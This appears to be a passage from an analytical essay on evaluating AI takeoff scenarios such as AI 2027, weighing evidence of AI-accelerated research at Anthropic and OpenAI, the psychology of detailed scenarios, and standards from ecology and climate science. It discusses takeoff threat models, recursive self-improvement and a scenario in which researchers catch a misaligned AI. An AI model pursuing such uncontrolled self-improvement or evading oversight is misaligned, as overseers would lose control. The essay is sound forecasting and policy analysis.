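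The observer also found that security and governance developments were arriving earlier than the scenario predicted, while capabilities were arriving later. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself about a year before Agent-2 has comparable abilities in the story. A single figure for pace averages out this difference, which would matter a great deal to a government.

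A 2025 survey of forecasters helps show which of a scenario's misses are evidence about takeoff in particular. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%. *AI 2027* also overestimated the score, so its miss is weak evidence against a fast takeoff relative to what forecasters generally expected. Respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, whereas *AI 2027* was close on its leading company's revenue.

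Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is harder to grade now because its most important dated claims are for 2027 and 2028. The growth of effective compute is easier to check, but people who reject the essay's conclusions could also accept that trend.

### Which successes count?

*AI 2027* predicted revenue well, but we would also expect revenue to grow quickly if AI became a very useful product that never did much to improve itself.

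Even accelerating revenue has an ordinary explanation. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. In a made-up example, if one company earns $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

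A discriminating prediction follows from one mechanism but not from its rivals. The likelihood ratio measures how well an observation discriminates. It is the probability of the observation if the mechanism is real, divided by its probability if the mechanism isn't real. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that AI is already greatly speeding up AI research. This probability and the others are invented.

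| Prediction | Chance if AI is speeding up research | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief if it comes true | Belief if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue triples in a year | 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 26% | 21% |
| Capabilities improve twice as fast, with no faster growth in chips or staff | 50% | 5% | 10 | 77% | 15% |

The revenue prediction hardly changes the reader's confidence in the scenario, whether it succeeds or fails. The second prediction could change that confidence a lot, so the scenario's supporters take a real risk by making it. Even 14 independent successes like the revenue prediction would multiply the odds that the scenario is right by only about 2.5, and confirmed predictions are rarely independent, because many follow from the same trend.

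A new rival explanation can weaken strong evidence. If a better training method could also have doubled the pace, the 5% might become 25%. The ratio then falls from 10 to 2, and the reader's final probability is 40% instead of 77%.

### Can a scenario be late forever?

Grading a scenario by pace also makes it harder to prove wrong. If coding still isn't automated in 2030, someone could conclude that events are moving at less than 40% of the scenario's speed and that the rest will happen later.

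The AI Futures Project defends its method by saying that estimating the pace is only part of it. The forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely". The forecaster estimates the pace and adjusts the forecast only if events are roughly on track, so a scenario can fail before anyone calculates its speed. Kokotajlo also uses the pace to check the models. At 60% to 75% of the story's speed, the Automated Coder arrives between mid-2027 and early 2028, close to what the other three methods give. The team's forecasts have also moved both earlier and later, which they wouldn't have done if the grading were only a way to protect the original date.

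The defence needs the method to state in advance what a different direction would look like, and the method doesn't. The method also sets no minimum pace. The Chinese government's failure to merge the country's AI projects looks like a change of direction, but it can't lower a score that counts only quantities. The grading therefore tests the political links least, and those are the links *AI 2027* specifies least.

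A single multiplier also describes a feedback loop poorly. If the loop is weaker than in the scenario, progress could stay near the predicted pace for years and then fail to accelerate. The project partly allows for this by running its model with slower growth in computing power and staff. In February, that moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The better test is how much AI speeds up AI research. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, a speedup that people who expect AI to contribute little would not predict.

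### Twice as fast at Anthropic

In November, METR published the closest thing so far to a test of this link. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to study internal data and interview staff over about 11 weeks. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

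Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed to the initial rise in late 2025.

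A doubling in the rate of progress is much better evidence than revenue. The earlier rate already included the usual growth in chips and staff, so doubling it requires something new. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that growth in computing power hasn't accelerated, while growth in research labour, including AI's contribution, has.

Doubling overall progress takes more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that because computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra puts this increase in labour at about four- to ninefold. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so the productivity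 uplift needed today may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold uplift.

In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, self-sustaining acceleration required roughly a tenfold uplift from a model 16 index points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's latest internal models are presumably more than 16 points above it, so they would need a larger uplift.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is consistent with the scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of the year, because 1.9 refers to software alone and 1.7 to all progress. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that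 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Progress was running at 65% of the scenario's predicted pace in February, but by November it was ahead of schedule on the quantity that matters most to the scenario's mechanism.

All the forecasters now think that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. As one of several methods, they kept only the simulations that show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November, which gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May gives a later date. This filtering changes the parameters but not the equations, and an observation so unlikely under the model could also mean that the equations are wrong. Lifland and colleagues consider both possibilities but don't reach a firm conclusion.

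### What else could explain it?

One rival explanation is that progress jumped once. Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of larger models, and if Anthropic trained it with an unusually large amount of compute, progress may slow again afterwards. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos and an unchanged underlying rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a substantial jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. On this reading, AI probably still helps, but less than the headline figure suggests.

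New training methods are another possibility. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures, around the time companies introduced reasoning models. Companies were also giving models more compute to answer each question and using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Reasoning models arrived during METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain the whole change at Anthropic, but they show that progress can speed up without AI doing the research.

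The index may also exaggerate the change. When METR includes models from all developers, the acceleration is only 1.4-fold. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

Even if AI caused the acceleration, the loop may not sustain itself. Davidson divides it into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thinks METR's result shows the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. The result also counts against the strongest bottleneck view, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute, as in Whitfill and Wu's alternative specification. But a shortage of compute could still become important later, and the third stage looks only a little stronger than before. Davidson concludes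 that it "still could go either way".

All of this depends heavily on the 80% estimate. If AI caused only 40% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, its contribution would be about 1.4-fold instead of 1.7-fold, which is much closer to what Greenblatt expected. METR's reasons for the estimate aren't public, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to share its highest-level conclusions and describe what it had to leave out. It says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might well weigh it differently.

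In an earlier case, redaction hid evidence that the public could have used to test a scenario. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said it was plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A member of the public checking *AI 2027* in August would have had only the more reassuring version.

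### A sudden fall in loss at OpenAI

OpenAI went further and published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures help competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

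This is consistent with AI finding better algorithms, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a less dramatic explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used the computing power it had accumulated. The AI Futures Project's grading offers some support, since the project thought in February that no leading company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's. If gw is right, the factor of seven is misleading partly because the earlier rate was so low. But two years of progress at that rate would lower the loss by only 0.044, and it has fallen by about 0.1 since February. Extra compute, a higher normal rate or AI assistance would have to explain the rest.

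Loss also misses a large part of what makes models capable. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own curve in reply, emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Until someone tests that, the fall in loss is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement.

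The rival explanations do disagree about what should happen next. The predictions below are proposals, and the thresholds are open to argument.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | If the causes were mostly one-off | If AI is driving progress |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index during the year | Below 1.3 times the 2024–25 rate | At least 1.9 times that rate |
| OpenAI's loss, if computing power grows no faster than before | Falls much more slowly once the backlog is gone | Keeps falling at the 2026 rate or faster |
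| Research projects chosen at random to go without AI | Finish only slightly later | Take several times as long |

Outsiders can check the first two only if the companies keep publishing. For the loss curve, they would also need each model's training compute, which is among the data Cunningham and colleagues asked for. The third would test the cause most directly, but it is getting harder to run because more developers now refuse to work without AI, as METR found.

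## When does a scenario inform a decision, and when does it only convey a mood?

Governments, companies and individuals will make many decisions about AI before anyone knows whether the acceleration of 2026 lasts, and some of them will rely on scenarios. Psychologists have found that a detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely without adding any evidence for it.

### How detail persuades

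Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The second possibility can't be more likely than the first, since it requires an invasion as well as the suspension. But the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion.

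The same thing happened with 245 students. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. A Soviet invasion of Poland could easily have led to a diplomatic break, and thinking of this makes people raise their estimate that both would happen. In their experiments, adding a cause tended to raise estimates when the cause explained the outcome well, seemed fairly likely in itself and wasn't the first one a reader would think of.

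This is awkward for anyone who wants scenarios to state their mechanisms, because a good mechanism provides a plausible, non-obvious cause. That cause gives critics something to check, but it also makes the story more convincing to readers who don't check it.

One objection is that the two groups were different people. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to the suspension that the others had overlooked, so the gap would reflect the first group's lack of imagination rather than the second group's faulty logic. That may explain part of the result. Even so, professional forecasters' estimates were more than three times as high because of what the question mentioned, and the author of a scenario chooses what to mention.

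Fairly simple changes reduce the error. In another experiment, 65% of students gave a higher estimate for the number of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for the number who had had a heart attack. When students first had to estimate how many men were over 55, the share making this mistake fell to 31%. When they also had to give numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, it fell to 11%. Readers of a takeoff scenario can do something similar by estimating how likely each link is before they estimate how likely the whole scenario is.

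### When the probabilities add up to 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried scenario exercises on political experts for a 2005 book on expert judgement. The experts imagined many ways Canada might break up, and many futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, according to Econlib (2006), the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Scaling that total back to 100% would reduce a 30% estimate to 19%.

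LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that the inflation was greater for more detailed scenarios, and for scenarios about change rather than continuity. Experts were more susceptible to it than people with only general knowledge. Tetlock also divided forecasters into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes normally forecast better, but the exercises misled them more. When Tetlock's team pointed out that their probabilities didn't add up to 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the ones they had made during the exercise.

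Takeoff scenarios describe drastic change in great detail, and many of their readers are specialists who try hard to take strange possibilities seriously. If Tetlock's results apply here, these readers are especially likely to overestimate how likely the described events are.

The exercises also raised the experts' probabilities for events that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate. This is weaker evidence than the probabilities that added up to 158%, which are a mistake whatever happened to Canada. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and it comes from two countries whose futures could have turned out differently. If Canada had broken up, the same exercise would have seemed to improve the forecasts.

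In a talk published by Edge, Tetlock describes how people judge a forecast by whether its story is interesting, which is easier than judging whether it is accurate. He still recommends scenarios for thinking about the past. People tend to misremember how uncertain they were, and imagining how events might have gone differently helps them recall that uncertainty.

### What scenarios do to managers' judgement

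Planners would reply that they use scenarios to get managers to stop assuming that the future will resemble the present, not to estimate probabilities. Royal Dutch Shell took up the method in the late 1960s, and its response to the 1973 oil crisis got other companies interested. By 1981, 38% of the 1,000 largest American companies reported using scenarios.

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether using scenarios makes people less confident. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested business students on quantities such as a company's market share or profit margin. The students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, but the study had no control group. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios use one bias, the tendency to believe detailed stories, to counteract another, overconfidence.

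In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 psychology students one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked for forecasts covering the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made the students more confident, and reading two conflicting scenarios didn't make them less confident than reading one.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied the question outside the classroom, in three workshops at American transport agencies that were deciding on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each person judged the proposed investments before seeing any scenario. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing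 the groups by type of employer. Each group discussed its scenario, watched a video about it, and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. The participants then judged the investments again, heard about the other scenarios, and judged the investments a third time.

The workshops had almost no effect on overall confidence. At an ocean port, 69.5% of judgements changed after people saw several scenarios, but average confidence was 81% both before and after.

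A single scenario shifted people's opinions of an investment towards what their group had found in that scenario. When people changed their minds about an investment their group had found useful, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. When the group had found the investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% of all changes. People who had been certain beforehand were about half as likely to change their minds.

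After seeing several scenarios, people also became more willing to choose flexible strategies. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and three more flexible strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%.

These results are suggestive but not conclusive. There was no control group here either, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had similar effects. The group votes that defined "useful" included those of the people whose opinions then shifted, which would produce some of the pattern automatically. The statistical tests on flexibility also treat 351 recommendations from 27 people as independent.

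None of these studies tested whether the decisions got better. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, count 23 ways of building scenarios and note that researchers have tested few of them for effectiveness. Most of the evidence that scenarios improve decisions comes from success stories, and companies have little reason to publicise the scenarios that didn't help.

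The result about single scenarios is probably the most relevant to AI. Someone who has read only *AI 2027* is likely to favour measures that would help in that future, such as protecting model weights from spies, and may pay less attention to measures that matter more if AI progress levels off. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises could have the same effect, since every game starts from the same point in that story. Reading all the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios should lead to more flexible plans, if the workshop result holds.

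### Ten links at 80% each

If a scenario has ten links and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

So a reader who finds every step of a story quite likely should apparently give the whole story only an 11% chance. But Tversky and Kahneman note that people tend to overrate the chance of outcomes that need a series of likely steps, and underrate the chance of outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Each step of a careful plan usually succeeds, but the plan can fail in many ways.

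This calculation assumes the links are independent, and in a takeoff scenario they usually aren't. If AI has already automated coding and made research several times faster, the next milestone becomes more likely. The right number for each link is its probability given that the earlier ones have held. If the first five links each have an 80% chance, and the next five each have a 95% chance once those have held, the chance of the whole chain is about 25%.

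Links can also share a cause. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI research is the kind of work that AI does well. If it is, each link has a 95% chance of holding, and if it isn't, each has a 20% chance. Each link still has an 80% chance overall, because 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, but the chance that all ten hold is now 48%.

Several routes may also lead to the same outcome. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in both endings, so its arrival doesn't depend on the committee's vote. It probably doesn't depend on the theft of Agent-2 either.

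| Assumption | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Ten independent links at 80% | 11% |
| Five links at 80%, then five at 95% | 25% |
| Ten links at 80% that share a cause | 48% |
| Three independent routes, each with ten independent links at 80% | 29% |

So the 11% doesn't refute a scenario. With ten links at 80%, the chance of the whole chain can be anything from 0% to 80%, depending on how the links are related. A sceptic could also lower the figure by splitting one link into five and giving each of them 80% too.

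But this defence makes a causal claim, that the later links are nearly certain once the earlier ones hold, and anyone who uses it should be able to explain why. *AI 2027* gives at least a rough explanation of how faster research would produce superintelligence, but much less reason to think that warning signs would lead a committee to slow down.

The defence also works only for broad outcomes. Many sequences of events could lead to "superintelligence by 2030", but only one matches the exact plot of *AI 2027*, and a decision may depend on that plot. If a government's plan works only when researchers catch a misaligned AI, the government has to include the chance of that step when it judges how likely the plan is to work.

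### What did *AI 2027* change?

*AI 2027* reached many people. Within a few weeks, the AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people had visited its website, and its team had given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. A video about the scenario got millions of views. Aschenbrenner's earlier essays were "widely read in policy circles", according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprinted New York Times column.

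The style contributed to this. The team worked on hundreds of predictions for nearly a year before Scott Alexander rewrote them as a story, and Eli Lifland told the columnist that they wanted to make their expectations engaging to read. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, reviewed the result and said it didn't seem grounded in scientific evidence.

There is much less evidence that the scenario changed decisions. titotal reports having seen people base life decisions on it. It is easy to find people who say they are saving less for retirement or putting off having children because of short AI timelines. Someone who works on AI governance knows colleagues who chose jobs partly because they expected powerful AI soon, but doesn't think *AI 2027* was any colleague's only reason.

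A decision that someone makes after reading a scenario may have had other causes. Someone who changed careers after reading *AI 2027* probably read it because they were already worried about AI, so judging its effect requires asking what they would have done if it had never come out. Similarly, a minister who mentions a scenario in a speech may be using it to illustrate a policy they already supported.

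### Should anyone act on a weak model?

titotal concluded from the faults in the timelines model that people shouldn't promote such forecasts as a guide to action, because readers would make serious decisions based on what was really a rough toy model. titotal recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and warns against actions that could go badly wrong if the forecast is mistaken.

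The governance specialist accepts most of the technical criticism but disagrees with this conclusion. Most people have done almost nothing about AI, so the few who react to *AI 2027* may be acting more sensibly than everyone else. Doing nothing also relies on a model, one in which keeping your current job and plans will work out fine. And the harm from reacting is mostly tolerable. A computer science student who drops out to work on AI safety might regret it if AI takes thirty years, but she will probably be able to find another job.

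This is a good defence of hedging, but it doesn't rely much on *AI 2027*. It needs only a reasonable chance of powerful AI within a few decades, which many people accept without any timelines model. If someone would make the same choice whether the median date were 2028 or 2045, the model didn't inform that choice, and its faults don't undermine it.

The specialist also argues that robust plans may not exist, at least in governance. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years might try to work with the current administration or on state laws. Someone who expects it in thirty years might do better to build expertise in industry or a federal institution. Splitting effort between these approaches could turn out badly on either timeline.

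| Plan | Value if powerful AI comes soon | Value if it takes decades |
|---|---|---|
| Seek influence now | 10 | 4 |
| Build expertise first | 2 | 8 |
| Do some of each | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Seeking influence now has the highest expected value if the chance that powerful AI comes soon is above one in three, and building expertise does if the chance is lower. At exactly one in three, both are worth 6 and the mixed plan is worth 5.5, so the mixed plan is never the best choice. But if the mixed plan were worth 6.5, it would be best whenever the chance was between 25% and about 42%. Whether a robust plan exists depends on these values, and neither side of the dispute estimates them.

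In this example, a model that raises the probability from 10% to 25% doesn't change the plan, but one that raises it from 25% to 45% does. Weak models are therefore most dangerous when the right plan depends heavily on the date. The specialist thinks robust plans are also hardest to find in those cases. titotal's worry is justified there, but it matters much less to someone deciding whether to learn more about AI, which is worth doing at almost any of these probabilities.

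The specialist concedes that false alarms may be especially harmful in governance, because officials could stop listening to people who were wrong once. Waiting for better models also has a downside if time is short. Both sides could agree that the answer depends on what a particular person stands to gain or lose, though titotal would presumably still object to presenting the model as rigorous research.

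A third position, from a commenter who worked on technology forecasts for more than a decade, is that such reports are valuable because they let readers change the assumptions and see what happens. The commenter ranks *AI 2027* among the best 1% of these reports, including ones that companies pay thousands of dollars for, but says that readers who just believe the conclusion tend to fare badly.

### Change one link

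That suggests a practical test for whether a scenario can inform a decision. The test is only a proposal, though it resembles the sensitivity tests that decision analysts use.

To test whether a scenario informs a decision, a reader can name the decision, who has to make it and the options, then work out which option is best if the scenario happens as written. The reader can then change one causal link, follow the consequences through the rest of the scenario, and work out the best option again. If it is different, the decision depends on that link, so it is worth looking for evidence about it. If no change to any link affects the choice, the decision-maker can go ahead without settling which version is right. If the scenario is too vague for anyone to work out what would follow from the change, it only conveys a mood about that link and can't inform a decision that depends on it.

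One business case passes the test with very little detail. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) retells the story of a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. After considering scenarios, its managers reduced their dependence on Enron, and the credit union survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. The link that mattered was Enron's continued support. The managers didn't need to foresee the accounting scandal to recognize that relying on a single sponsor would be a bad plan if that support ended.

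A harder case is whether a legislature should require AI companies to report how far they have automated their own research. The reports might cover how much AI speeds up the work, how much of it AI does with little supervision, and how much computing power goes to internal AI agents. Suppose the options are to leave disclosure voluntary, require a yearly public report, or require a monthly confidential report to a government agency.

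If events follow *AI 2027*, monthly reports are the best of these options. Only nine months pass between automated coding and superintelligence, so an annual report could miss the whole takeoff. The table shows how changing individual links affects the choice.

| Change to the scenario | Consequence | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coding arrives in 2030 | The same takeoff, three years later | Monthly reports, with more time to design them |
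| China never steals the model | Less pressure to race, but research is just as fast | Monthly reports |
| Research doubles in speed, then the feedback loop fades | Years pass between milestones | Annual reports |
| Companies would give the agency the same figures anyway | The law adds little | Voluntary disclosure |
| The agency can't or won't act on what it learns | The reports go unread | Voluntary disclosure, unless the law also requires a response |

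The choice here doesn't depend on the date of automated coding, which has been the subject of much of the argument over *AI 2027*. It doesn't depend on the theft either, although the theft might be a reason to keep the reports confidential.

The strength of the feedback loop matters, but a more flexible rule would make it matter less. The law could require annual reports at first and monthly ones after a company's research speeds up by a set factor. The rule would then depend on how well companies measure the speed-up, and staff surveys probably exaggerate it.

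OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily released some internal data, but Anthropic's redactions and its reassuring public risk report in August suggest that an agency relying on voluntary disclosure might have got the figures late or not at all. This favours requiring disclosure, though a law that allowed the same redactions would achieve little.

The last link is the most important, and *AI 2027* describes it least well. Its committee could vote either way on the same evidence, so a legislator can't learn from the story what kind of report would persuade an agency to act. The scenario can help a legislator decide how often companies should report, but it only conveys a mood about whether reporting would help.

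Some invented numbers show how these links combine. Let $p$ be the chance of a fast takeoff, and $q$ the chance that, if one happens, the reports prompt a useful response that nobody would have made otherwise. Suppose that the reports cost a thousandth as much as such a response would be worth. They are then worth requiring if

$$p \times q > 0.001$$

If $q$ is 5%, the reports are worthwhile whether $p$ is 40% or 10%, since the product $pq$ is 0.02 or 0.005. If $q$ is 0.5%, they are worthwhile when $p$ is 40% but not when it is 10%. If the agency would never act, the reports are worthless however likely a takeoff is.

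The forecast would matter more for a more expensive policy. Suppose a legislature is considering a long halt to large training runs. The halt would cost a tenth of what preventing a disaster would be worth, and it would have a 50% chance of preventing one if a fast takeoff would otherwise happen. It is worthwhile if $p$, the probability of a fast takeoff, is 40%, but not if it is 10%. The decision therefore depends heavily on the quality of the takeoff model, and the faults that titotal found in its timelines matter a great deal too.

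Because the test changes one link at a time, it can miss two changes that make no difference separately but would change the decision together. It also requires someone to judge which option is best, and people with different values will disagree about that even if they accept the same scenario.

### Stories that only draw attention

A story can be useful without passing this test. Tversky and Kahneman warned against using scenarios to estimate probabilities, but thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. If an official who has never heard of automated AI research reads *AI 2027* and asks for a briefing, the story has been useful even if all its dates are wrong. The New York Times columnist disagreed with some of its predictions and doubted that progress would be so smooth, but thought the exercise worthwhile because people will need to start imagining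 very strange futures.

The official should then get the probabilities from somewhere else and ask which risks the story left out. The columnist points out that a dramatic story may miss more boring outcomes, such as one in which AI is generally well behaved. Some serious problems are also hard to dramatise, such as an agency receiving accurate reports every month but never assigning anyone to read them.

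## What should a takeoff scenario have to state?

An official who wants to use a scenario for more than deciding to request a briefing needs to know what it claims, why each step should follow, and how sure its authors are. The Centre for Future Generations cites a literature review that found that foresight work on technology policy still lacks standard frameworks. Ecologists, climate scientists and grant-makers have faced similar problems, and parts of their rules would work for AI scenarios.

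### How ecologists describe a simulation

Many ecologists use agent-based models, which simulate individual animals or people and let the group's behaviour emerge from what they do. Early descriptions often left out so much that nobody else could rebuild the models. In 2006, a group of modellers proposed a standard format for these descriptions called ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details). *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out the current version.

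An ODD description has seven parts: the model's purpose, the things in the model and the quantities that describe them, what happens in what order, the design concepts, the starting conditions, any outside data, and each process in enough detail for a reader to program it again.

Grimm and colleagues object when modelers say only that a model's purpose is to "explore" something, because readers can't judge whether the model has succeeded. They want modelers to state a clear question and the observed patterns they will use to test whether the model is realistic enough. A pattern can be as simple as one quantity rising while another falls, as long as anyone can check for it. They also suggest giving the basis for every parameter value, such as a publication or a calibration method.

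Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." Modellers tend to describe the model as they imagine it, which is simpler than the code. *AI 2027* similarly presented a curve, fitted to RE-Bench scores, that its simulation never used.

Grimm and colleagues think most of the format could serve for any simulation, and takeoff models would fit it fairly well. But a clear description doesn't make a model correct. Ecologists can check whether simulated birds move like real flocks, but nobody has seen a takeoff, so a takeoff model has to be checked against patterns from the years before it. People also have to adopt the format, and the share of papers that use ODD has grown significantly only in the life sciences and has changed little overall since 2011.

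### Confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, summarises findings that range from near-certain to speculative. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells report writers to separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and "likely" means at least 66%. Confidence is a judgement, expressed in words, about how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Writers may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

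How precise the authors should be depends on what they know. The takeoff examples in this table are additions to the IPCC's scheme.

| What the authors know | What they should report | A possible takeoff example |
|---|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood | The factors that govern it and the indicators to watch | How a government reacts to signs of misalignment |
| Only the direction of an effect | The direction, and why the opposite is unlikely | More computing power for experiments speeds up research |
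| A range | The range, what sets its limits, and the assumptions | Algorithmic efficiency grows 3 to 10 times a year |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, including unlikely extremes | Next year's growth in computing power |

Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to have high confidence in the evidence before they give a probability for an event. Applied strictly, this rule would probably forbid probabilities for most takeoff dates. AI forecasters have a good reason to break it, because others can later score a probability but not a statement of low confidence. They could give the probability and state their low confidence next to it.

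IPCC authors also report their certainty in a conditional finding separately from their certainty in its condition. "If AI automates coding, research will speed up several-fold" and "AI will automate coding by 2028" would get separate grades, so a reader who doubts the date could still use the first claim. Authors should write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Experts also tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete or mistaken picture of how a system works. For example, the AI Futures Project's replacement for the timelines model behind *AI 2027* put full automation of coding about three to five years later, in significant part because it assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before that point.

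Expert agreement would be hard to use for AI. IPCC authors can compare work by many separate groups, and Mastrandrea and colleagues consider evidence most robust when it comes from several independent lines. Few people build takeoff models, and they often borrow each other's numbers, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is an emissions pathway from 2011 in which the world's carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Researchers chose it from around the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios, which assume no additional climate policy. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that it was always a worst case, but that many people presented it as "business as usual", the most likely result of doing nothing. They partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who build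 such scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

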